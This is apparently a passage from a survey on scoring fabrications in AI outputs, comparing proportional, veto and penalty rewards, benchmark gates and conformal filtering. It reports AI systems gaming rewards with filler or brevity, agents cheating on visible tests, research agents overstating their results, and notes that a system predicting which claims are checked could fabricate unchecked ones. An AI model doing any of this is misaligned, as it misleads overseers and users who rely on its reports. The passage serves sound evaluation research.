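This happens easily under a veto when outputs are long. Suppose a model writes eight reports of 100 claims each, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that a report contains no false claims is 0.6%, so about 95% of such groups have no clean report. All eight then get zero, even if one contains two fabrications and another contains nine. With 20 claims per report, all eight fail 3% of the time, so a veto can still guide the training of a system that writes short answers.

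Penalty scoring works better against habitual embellishment because removing even one fabrication always raises the score. It should be paired with training that helps the model judge how likely its claims are to be true, and leaving out a doubtful claim should not lower the score. Proportional scoring also distinguishes better reports from worse ones, but a model can raise its score by adding filler instead of removing fabrications.

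### If embellishment is strategic

A veto, which rejects the whole output over one fabrication, helps deter strategic embellishment when the grader can make only a few checks and the system has not yet fabricated anything. For longer tasks, a large penalty for each fabrication works better, provided the total score can fall below zero, because it continues to discourage fabrication after the first one. Under either rule, the system must be able to admit a fabrication without losing more points than it would by staying silent.

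Graders should announce the penalty but keep the choice of checks secret. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and no such statement. Knowing exactly what the check covered seems to have encouraged agents to satisfy it instead of doing the task.

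Checks also deter more when they target the claims that a system would gain most by inventing. Suppose eight of the school summary's 20 claims cite studies, and the grader checks five of those eight at random. The chance of finding a single invented study rises from 25% to 62.5%. Under a veto, the invention would then have to make a passing summary about 2.7 times as valuable to be worth the risk. But if the system can predict which five the grader will check, it can invent one of the other three without risk, however severe the penalty.

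## What happened when models were trained under each rule

Researchers have trained language models with rewards that resemble proportional, veto and penalty scoring. In the best-known comparison, a veto-like reward removed more false claims than a proportional one and reduced answer quality less. But that experiment changed the verifier as well as the rule. When another team trained five models with each reward, the results were nearly the same.

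### How training with a factuality reward works

Most of these experiments used the form of reinforcement learning described in the previous section. The model answers each request several times, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. This repeats with new requests, often for thousands of steps.

A separate term, the KL penalty, pulls the model back toward the way it wrote before training. Developers choose its strength. A weak penalty gives the model more freedom to improve, but also to find odd ways of scoring well.

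### A proportional reward and a binary one

Two teams, led by different researchers named Chen, designed the rewards that matter most here. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a proportional reward with two additions. If VeriScore finds support for *F* of an answer's *T* claims, the reward is:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first term is roughly the share of supported claims. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero and slightly favors longer answers, since one true claim scores 1/2 and 20 true claims score 20/21. The second term grows with the number of supported claims, so it rewards detail. In the third, *R* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful.

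The score weights detail by λ and relevance by μ. For their main model, the researchers set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. The school summary would then score 19/21, or about 0.90, plus 0.1 if the judge preferred it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a binary reward. A search tool picks eight passages from web pages that the researchers collected in advance for each request. A verifier model then checks the whole answer against those passages. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Leaving information out does not lower the reward, and "I don't know" receives the full reward.

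This reward is a lenient veto, because the verifier is instructed to accept statements that the passages neither support nor contradict. An invented 14-school trial would usually pass if no passage mentioned such a trial, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported. The binary reward is therefore better at catching wrong facts than invented studies.

### Eight answers to one request

Suppose a model writes eight school summaries of 20 claims each, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The table compares the two rewards, leaving out the terms for detail and relevance.

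| False claims in the summary | Proportional reward | Compared with average | Binary reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two summaries) | 0.95 | +0.10 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 (two summaries) | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.76 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.25 |

The binary reward is the same for a summary with one false claim as for one with five, so the model gets no credit for reducing false claims unless it eliminates them. The proportional reward gives that credit, but the summaries with one false claim score above average, so training makes them more likely, including the false claim. With the binary reward, only the two clean summaries become more likely.

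The model would learn nothing from the binary reward if all eight summaries passed or, as with any veto, if all eight failed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends a binary reward when the model already succeeds some of the time, and partial credit when every attempt scores zero. It warns that partial credit needs protection against gaming. It advises developers to test a reward on hand-made good, bad and nearly good answers before training, because a faulty reward can look exactly like a model failing to learn.

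Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues' model wrote biographies with about 30 claims each, 21 of them unsupported. A strict veto on any unsupported claim would have failed nearly all of these biographies, which should have been a serious problem for training. Training probably worked anyway because the verifier was lenient, and perhaps because the training requests, which came from real conversations with chatbots, were easier than the biographies.

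### Results for Qwen3-8B

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the table, a claim in a long answer counts as false if the evidence doesn't support it. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model compares answers for quality, with an adjustment for length.

| Measure | Original model | Proportional reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
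| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average on ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward beat the proportional reward by only about three points. Its lead was much larger on short answers and on AlpacaEval. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, its lead on long answers was wider. The binary reward reduced false claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while the proportional reward reduced them to 46.9%.

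The binary reward made biographies much shorter while removing few correct claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell by about 16, to about five per biography, so a typical biography would still fail a strict veto.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test about well-known and obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 712 to 268, and right answers fell from about 204 to 180. When the researchers told it to guess every time, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

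The team also trained the model with a reward for overall quality, using a language model as the judge. False claims in long answers then rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This is direct evidence that rewarding impressive answers can train a model to embellish.

### Gaming the rewards with filler and brevity

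A model can raise its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage, which researchers call reward hacking. With a proportional reward, it can do this by adding filler. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues said he was an immigration attorney, offered to provide general information, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls this problem dilution.

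Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested how much each part of their reward contributed. The figures are averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
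| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weighted heavily | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the least popular answers, because it added general statements that had little to do with the question. Also training for relevance lowered precision by less than two points and made the answers slightly more popular than the original model's. Proportional training therefore doesn't have to make answers worse, but it needs a separate check on whether they address the question.

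A reward for precision can also make a model say too little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to maximize the share of its claims that were supported. On one test, precision rose from 53% to 65%, while recall fell from 50% to 47%. On another, a judge preferred the new answers only 30% of the time. When the researchers also rewarded the number of claims, precision on the first test was 57% and recall rose to 62%. On the second test, the judge preferred the answers 70% of the time.

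However, counting claims can bring back filler. Li and colleagues' own method instead uses a checklist of verified facts for each question. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) similarly rewards answers for covering a list of relevant information. A checklist gives no credit for filler such as true facts about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes.

The easiest way to game the binary reward is to write short answers, because they give the verifier less to contradict. This fits the earlier calculation that a veto with no reward for length favors a single obvious truth. In the experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a penalty for drifting from the original model kept answers from becoming too short. The model gave brief, uninformative answers when the penalty's weight was 0.001, but its answers stayed useful at 0.003.

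The October 2025 version of their paper is inconsistent about the weight of the KL penalty. It lists 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B experiment, the same value that caused the collapse in the separate test. The test may have used Qwen3-4B, for which the paper lists 0.003. Either way, the good results depended on the KL penalty as well as the veto, and a developer who copied only the veto could get a model that outputs almost nothing.

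### Did the veto cause the improvement?

The comparison on Qwen3-8B can't show how much of the binary reward's advantage came from the aggregation rule, because the two training runs differed in other ways:

- **Verification.** VeriScore checks each claim separately and requires support. The binary verifier reads the whole answer and looks for contradictions, so it doesn't penalize true claims that its search fails to confirm.
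- **Abstention.** "I don't know" earns the full binary reward. It contains no supported claims, so the proportional formula gives it zero for accuracy. This could explain much of the gap on short questions.
- **Relevance.** Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their proportional reward as VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that the other team found necessary. That could explain much of the drop on AlpacaEval.
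- **Training time.** The binary run lasted about 2,000 steps. The researchers stopped the proportional run at 1,000 because the model was getting worse at general tasks.

The binary reward came out slightly ahead in the final test of long answers, even though the test checked each claim for support, which is closer to what the proportional reward had trained the model to do.

The team tried three other rewards that help separate the effects. The table shows which combinations they tested.

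| What the verifier checks | Share of claims that pass | Pass if at least half the claims pass | Pass only if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim, for support | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Each claim, for contradiction | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Whole answer, for contradiction | Tested a 0–10 rating instead | Not applicable | Tested (the binary reward) |

When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. So the binary reward's advantage did not come only from the more forgiving standard of checking for contradictions instead of support.

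Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5 also lowered the quality of the answers. This did not test a veto, because an answer with half its claims supported would earn as much as a perfect one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the drawback of such a cutoff in a different task, drawing boxes around objects in images. Models trained with a pass-or-fail reward matched the others at an easy standard but fell behind when the test required a closer fit. More attempts per image did not help, although that comparison also changed the training method.

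The 0–10 rating is the most informative of the three tests because it used the same verifier model to judge the whole answer. The model trained on this rating learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly, and the binary reward again worked better. This supports the idea that a pass-or-fail reward is harder to game than a finer score.

The verifier rated how confident it was that the answer contained an error. Its instructions set a score of 3 or 4 for one clear contradiction and 0 to 2 for several, no matter how many true claims the answer also made, so the scoring was not proportional either. The test therefore compared a strict veto with a graded one.

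A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice using one verifier's verdicts on individual claims, once rewarding the share of claims that pass and once applying a veto. Both runs would need the same relevance term, credit for abstaining, KL penalty and number of steps. Researchers should also count invented sources separately from wrong facts, because a rule that reduces one may not reduce the other.

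### When other teams tried the rewards

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a second comparison. It trained five models with both rewards as baselines for its own method. Its proportional reward included terms for detail and relevance. The table shows the average F1 score on five sets of questions.

| Model | Original | Proportional reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
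| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. The results depended far more on which model was trained than on which reward was used. Llama-3.1-8B's large gains came from recall, which rose from 68% to 81%, while its precision stayed at about 63% under both rewards. Because precision held steady, the trained model was including more false claims as well as more true ones.

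The results differ most for biographies written by Qwen3-8B. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that the binary reward cut unsupported claims from 76% to 46%. Luo and colleagues trained the same model with the same kind of reward and found almost no change, with 69% before training and 70% after.

Different training questions, settings or evidence could explain this. Researchers also tend to tune a baseline less carefully than the method they are proposing, so the failure to find a benefit is not conclusive. But it does make the original result look less dependable, and it does not support the claim that a veto is better than proportional scoring with a relevance term.

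Luo and colleagues' own method worked better than either reward. They labeled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on how many of its claims had support. They then trained the model to produce those labels itself and to write its final answer from the reliable steps. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60% to 71%, while recall fell from 79% to 73%. Teaching a model to recognize its doubtful claims seems to have helped more than changing how the grader added them up.

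Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods, including the proportional reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but did not test the binary reward. In the proportional method's original setup, precision rose by only 1.1 percentage points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, about a tenth of the published gains. But their run had about a tenth of the published training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. The result shows that the method does little with such limited training, and leaves open whether the full version works.

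The five methods brought almost no improvement in the shared test. The proportional method did produce a small, statistically significant gain of 0.017 in F1 on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but the gain disappeared when they slightly raised the number of claims expected from a full answer.

The reproduction also shows that filler can get a high score under the proportional reward. Asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. Relevance could add at most 0.1 to the reward, so going off topic reduced it only slightly.

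About 36% of the biographies from this method contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, though the reward may not have caused them. The figure was as high as 46% among the other methods that gave long answers, and the original model averaged slightly more of these claims per biography (1.4) than the trained one (1.1). Irrelevant true claims clearly earned reward, but the model didn't learn to add more of them in this short run.

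Training often starts with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates example answers, and some apparent effects of a reward begin there. On a set of hard factual questions, the original model declined 81% and answered 15% wrongly. After the supervised stage of the proportional method, it declined only 42%. After the reward stage, it declined 41% and answered 53% wrongly. Almost all of the shift from declining to answering therefore happened before the reward was applied.

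Similarly, the method that produced one-word answers did so through its supervised stage, which used short quiz answers as examples. The average biography shrank from 274 words to three after that stage and stayed at three after reinforcement learning. Researchers who compare only the first and last versions of a model could easily blame the wrong stage of training.

### A penalty that taught models to refuse

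KnowRL, another of the reproduced methods, uses a form of penalty scoring. A right answer to a short question earns two points, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal earns one. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, points, which is more than refusing earns only if *p* is above two-thirds.

In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of questions. A fifth run used the same scoring rule but began with a supervised stage and had a lower learning rate, and its model refused only about 0.2%. The refusal rate therefore depended on how the researchers trained the model, and none of the five runs produced a model that made good use of the option to abstain.

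Reported accuracy can be misleading when it leaves out refusals. On 500 hard questions, the version released by KnowRL's developers went from 2.0% to 5.7% accuracy by this measure. But it also went from refusing 10% of the questions to refusing 93%, and its right answers fell from nine to two.

The model's wrong answers had also fallen, from about 440 to 33. Under KnowRL's scoring of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, its total for the 500 questions would rise from about −370 to about +436. A user who prefers no answer to a false one might welcome the change, but the model had not learned more facts.

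## Rules between proportion and veto

Many evaluators want an invented study to lower a report's score more than a wrong date would, without cancelling the credit for the rest of a good report. Recent designs do this by deducting a large fixed penalty, rejecting reports that fail badly on any one dimension, withholding credit only from the parts that rest on the fabrication, or deleting doubtful claims before anyone reads them.

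### A six-point penalty for a fabricated source

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, November 2026) tested four AI agents on 65 medical questions. The reference answers came from recent Cochrane reviews, which pool the available trials of a treatment. The agents searched the medical literature and wrote short answers, and a model graded each answer against a list of criteria.

The right direction of effect earns three points and a correct estimate of its size earns two. Stating how certain the evidence is, citing relevant sources and reporting harms bring the total to between 10 and 12. Citing a source that doesn't exist, or that the agent never retrieved, costs six points, more than direction and estimate earn together. The score is:

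max(0, points earned − penalties) / points available

An otherwise perfect answer with a fabricated source scores between 40% (4/10) and 50% (6/12). Gumus counts any score below 60% as a failure, so the penalty for fabrication acts as a veto on passing, although better answers still score higher among those that fail. The penalty applies only once per answer, so a second fabricated source adds no further penalty.

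In Gumus's benchmark, a six-point penalty is at least half of what an answer can earn. With one point per claim, the same proportion of the school summary's 20 points would be 10 to 12 points, which would give it a score of 35–45%. Deducting only six points would give it (19 − 6)/20, or 65%. A wrong survey date would lose the summary only the point for that claim, leaving its score at 95%, whereas ordinary penalty scoring deducts the same amount for every false claim.

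Software applies the penalty by comparing the sources in each answer with a log of what the agent retrieved. In a pilot, Gumus had left this check to the judge model, which missed violations and reported ones that hadn't happened.

Even with this automatic check, the penalty mostly punished honest errors. It applied to 10 of 886 submitted answers, and in eight of those the agent had mistyped the identifier of a source it had retrieved. Only one answer cited an identifier that neither existed nor resembled a retrieved one. All ten answers failed, and nine would have passed without the penalty.

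### Rejecting a report for one failed dimension

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, May 2026) is a benchmark that tested three research agents, since replaced by newer ones, on 70 consulting tasks. Each report went through about 15 pass-or-fail checks. A former consultant then graded it from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. Fabricated data earns a zero for data integrity.

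If *V* is the percentage of checks passed and *R* is the average grade, the score is:

0.5*V* + 0.5 × 100*R*/3, or zero if any of the five grades is zero

To be accepted, a report also needs an average grade of at least 2.5 and a pass on at least 80% of the checks.

Suppose the school summary passes 95% of its checks and gets full marks for everything except data integrity, where it gets a zero for the invented trial. Its average grade is 12/5, or 2.4. It would score 47.5 + 40, or 87.5, without the zero rule, but the rule reduces its score to zero.

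The table shows how the three agents did.

| Agent | Reports accepted | Average score | Average without the zero rule | Reports with a zero grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 15.7% | 61.4 | 61.5 | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 52.6 | 57.2 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9% | 38.5 | 50.2 | 41.4% |

The average scores of o3 and Claude differ by 23 points, but their numbers of accepted reports differ by only two out of 70. A company choosing an agent whose reports it can use unedited would see almost no difference between them. Acceptance would also make a poor training signal, because all three agents failed on 45 of the 70 tasks.

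The zero rule never changed an acceptance decision. Asthana and colleagues found that all 57 reports with a zero grade also missed another threshold, but they kept the rule as a safeguard for future cases. It can't change those decisions either, because even a report with one zero and four perfect grades averages 2.4, below the required 2.5.

The rule lowers the average scores, mostly by giving zero to reports that were already poor. Without it, Claude's 29 affected reports would have averaged about 28 points, and Gemini's 21 affected reports would have averaged about 15. Few of them can have been like the school summary, which had one fabricated claim in otherwise excellent work.

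### An older version in translation

Translation companies combined penalties and vetoes before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from the 2010s, a reviewer marks each error in a translation as minor, major or critical. Common weights for these levels are 1, 5 and 25 penalty points. A common formula divides the total points by the number of words and subtracts the result from 100%.

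In a long text, even a heavy penalty for one error barely lowers the score. If a translated 1,000-word medicine leaflet contains one critical error, such as a dose ten times too high, it still scores 97.5%. Many companies therefore add a rule that a single critical error fails the translation, whatever its score. A fixed penalty for an invented study would likewise barely lower the score of a report with hundreds of claims.

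Severity in MQM depends mainly on how the error could affect the reader. A wrong number might be minor in a novel and critical in a leaflet. A rule like this could penalize an honest misreading of a safety study more heavily than an invented source for a side point.

### Zeroing only what rests on the fabrication

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) had AI systems carry out a whole research project, from reading the literature to writing the paper. The project came from a published study on decoding movement from brain recordings. A judge model rated 99 items from 0 to 4, and the experiments counted for half of the overall score.

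Eight "integrity gates" cover faults such as fabricated experiments, forbidden sources and conflicting results. A gate applies only on independently verifiable evidence, and it then gives a zero to the items that depend on the contaminated evidence. For the four most serious faults, including fabricated experiments, the whole project scores zero if nobody can establish how far the contamination extends. Suspicions without firm evidence are flagged for review but don't change the score.

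A version for the school summary would be:

true claims that don't rest on the fabrication / all claims

If nothing else rests on the invented trial, the summary scores 95%. If the main conclusion and two recommendations rest on it, the score is 16/20, or 80%. If the sourcing is so vague that the grader can't tell which claims rest on the trial, the score is zero. This gives writers a reason to show which source supports each claim.

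Only one gate was triggered across all the stage evaluations. In a paper by OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, the only figure came from a different results file than the one given in its caption, and it contradicted a table on the same page. The gate set the scores for two items about the paper's writing to zero. Given the benchmark's weights, this lowered the score by at most 2.4 points out of 100.

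The benchmark also gives credit for honest failure. For each claim a system must establish, the judge gives two ratings out of 4, one for how far the system carried out the work and one for how well the result supports the claim. A complete experiment with a negative result typically gets 3 for the work and 1 for the result, a total of 4 out of 8. A fabricated success would score 8 if the judge believed it and 0 if it triggered a gate. On these two ratings alone, fabrication has a higher expected score than honest failure only if the chance of detection is below 50%. If honest failure scored 0, fabrication would have the higher expected score at any chance of detection below 100%.

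The gates did not catch the most common misstatement, a false report of success. In the first round of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported that they had established eight of the ten required claims, but the judge found that only three of Sol's and four of Astra's met their criteria. Two systems that added research tools to GPT-5.5 also reported eight each, but only one of each system's claims met its criterion.

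Jiang and colleagues explain that systems often reported success on a narrower experiment than the task required. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had to show that its method still worked with 80% of the recorded brain signals missing, but tested it with only 30% missing. These reports earned no credit, because the judge ignores a system's own account of its success. But they didn't trigger a gate either, so a system lost nothing extra by overstating its results.

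The number of claims that met their criteria also depends on the judge. When GPT-6 Astra graded the same runs, it marked none of its own claims or GPT-5.6 Sol's as meeting the criteria.

### Deleting doubtful claims before release

The other three designs score an output after the system has finished it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes removing doubtful claims first, until the chance that all the remaining claims are true reaches a chosen level. This method, called conformal factuality, shortens the output to meet the veto's standard of no false claims.

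The method has four steps:

1. Collect *n* outputs whose claims people have already checked, and have a model give each claim a confidence score.
2. For each output, find the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim.
3. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of outputs that may still contain an error.
4. In each new output, delete every claim that scores below that cutoff.

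With 99 checked outputs and an α of 10%, the developer uses the 90th cutoff. If the new output comes from the same mix of requests, the cutoff it would need is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the others. There is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90, in which case the chosen cutoff is strict enough.

The guarantee doesn't require accurate confidence scores. If the scores are poor, the cutoff has to be higher, and the filter removes more true claims along with the false ones. But the guarantee holds on average over many outputs, not for each one. A filter calibrated on questions about famous people may also fail on questions about obscure people.

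Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and the invented trial scores 0.62. Five of the true claims also score below 0.80, so the official receives 14 claims, all true. The shorter summary passes a veto and has a precision of 100%, but its F1@20, which also counts coverage, drops from 95% to 82%. If the model had given the trial a confidence score of 0.90, the trial would have stayed in.

Mohri and Hashimoto filtered claims out of GPT-4's answers, which raised the share of biographies with no false claims from 30% to 80% and the share of fully correct math answers from 75% to 95%. The filter kept most of the claims in both cases.

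Later results show that filtering removes more claims at stricter levels. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, with a target of 95%. The filter kept 11% to 43% of claims. At those rates, a 20-claim summary would shrink to between two and nine claims. Depending on the model and the questions, only 17% to 60% of questions still got an answer with any claims left.

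The headline guarantee can mislead because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as a success. If the filter only just met its 95% target, 5 of every 100 answers would contain an unsupported claim. If only 17 of the 100 contained any claims, all five flawed answers would be among them, so about 29% of the answers users saw would be flawed. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) makes the related point that a filter can meet its guarantee while keeping too few claims to be useful.

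Judging each claim separately can also leave a conclusion without its support. The filter might delete the invented trial but keep the sentence "later starts therefore raise grades". To prevent this, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. The method maps which claims follow from which and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. But *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the method's guarantee assumes a correct map, which may not be available in practice.

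A filter protects the reader without penalizing the system. Unless the developer also uses the deleted claims in training, filtering doesn't make the system less likely to invent studies.

### Who decides what is material

The table shows how the scoring designs treat different errors in the school summary. It omits the filter because the filter responds to the model's confidence rather than the type of error.

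| Design | Wrong survey date | Invented trial, nothing rests on it | Invented trial, main conclusion rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty (10 points) | 95% | 45% | 45% |
| Zero for one failed dimension | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate limited by dependence | 95% | 95% | 80%, or 0% if nobody can trace the damage |

Only the gate limited by dependence gives a result that depends on what the trial supports, and its measure is crude. It counts the claims that rest on the fabrication, so losing the main conclusion lowers the score no more than losing a side remark. A grader who cares about the decision would have to give the conclusion more weight.

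Courts decide whether a lie was material after hearing both sides, while a benchmark's designers usually set the weights before seeing any answers. This is fairer to the systems being tested, but the designers have to guess which errors will matter. Gumus set the weights alone, and physicians were still reviewing the criteria when the results came out.

Leaving more to the grader creates a different problem, because graders may apply the same rule inconsistently. Gumus's rubric also deducts four points for citing a real but irrelevant source. Three judge models graded the same 169 answers and applied this penalty to 1%, 5% and 43% of them. The disagreement was large enough to change which agents Gumus could rank above others. Much of it may arise because the rubric doesn't say whether the penalty covers a source that the answer itself describes as indirect evidence.

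Medical experts also disagree about whether an invented source is material. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, whether errors in medical answers could change a diagnosis or treatment. Each answer had two reviewers, who agreed in 69% of cases. Fabricated evidence was one of four error types that caused most of the disagreement, because it changes a reader's confidence more than the reader's decisions. Without those four types, agreement rose to 84%.

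### Do graders notice fabricated evidence?

A severe penalty for fabrication has little effect if the grader doesn't notice the fabrication. In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues tested this with HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by doctors. They added one error to each of a model's answers and had a grader score both versions. When the error was fabricated evidence, they invented a study, statistic or guideline.

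The table shows which version scored higher.

| Added error | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Any of the 13 types | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| Fabricated evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% |

The grader did little better than chance on fabricated evidence, which raised the score almost as often as it lowered it. On two other medical benchmarks, the scores were the same for 83% and 92% of the pairs with fabricated evidence.

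A rubric could include a six-point penalty for a false fact and still almost never apply it to a fabrication, mainly because its criteria list what a good answer should contain. The people who write them can predict that an answer should tell someone with chest pain to seek help, but they can't predict which study a model will invent.

Adding a specific criterion for fabricated evidence raised detection to 91%. But the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. A system that cited the latest research would then risk the harshest penalty.

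Searching for evidence helped too. The researchers took 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had received the same score and checked each claim with a web search. The search flagged the added error in about 78% of the altered answers. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, so a veto based on this check would have rejected those answers too. Some of the flagged claims may have been false, since nobody had verified the originals.

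Gumus's log of retrieved sources is more reliable because it involves no judgment. But it works only when the grader controls the agent's search tools, and it doesn't show whether a real source supports the claim.

### Score jumps at the edge of a gate

Any gate turns a small difference in judgment into a large difference in score. In the consulting benchmark, a report with several factual errors earns a 1 for data integrity, while one with fabricated data earns a 0. If the grader gives the school summary a 1, its average grade is 2.6 and its score is about 91, high enough for acceptance, but a 0 reduces the score to zero.

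This boundary is hard to draw for references that mix details of several real publications, which made up most of the fabrications in İlter's audit. If one grader saw a badly garbled reference and another saw an invented study, their scores for the same summary would differ by 91 points. In the consulting benchmark, a second expert reviews each grade and should change a 0 to a 1 if the written explanation describes ordinary errors. This review catches inconsistent grading, but reasonable experts could still disagree.

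A grading scheme could make the cutoff less sharp by adding a penalty between those for error and fabrication. Gumus asks whether a mistyped identifier should be penalized as heavily as an invented one, since a typo makes a source hard to trace without inventing anything. Most of the nine answers that failed only because of the penalty would have passed if the grader had deducted only one point for an identifier that closely resembled a retrieved one. But a system that learned about this exception could disguise inventions as typos, so the grader would need to confirm that the intended source supports the claim.

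A grader could also scale the penalty by how likely it is that the source is invented. With a 10-point penalty, the grader would deduct six points for a source that is 60% likely to be fake. This removes the jump, but it also takes points from honest writers whose sources are obscure. Jiang and colleagues avoid that by leaving the score alone until someone has verified the fabrication, but their approach lets doubtful cases through.
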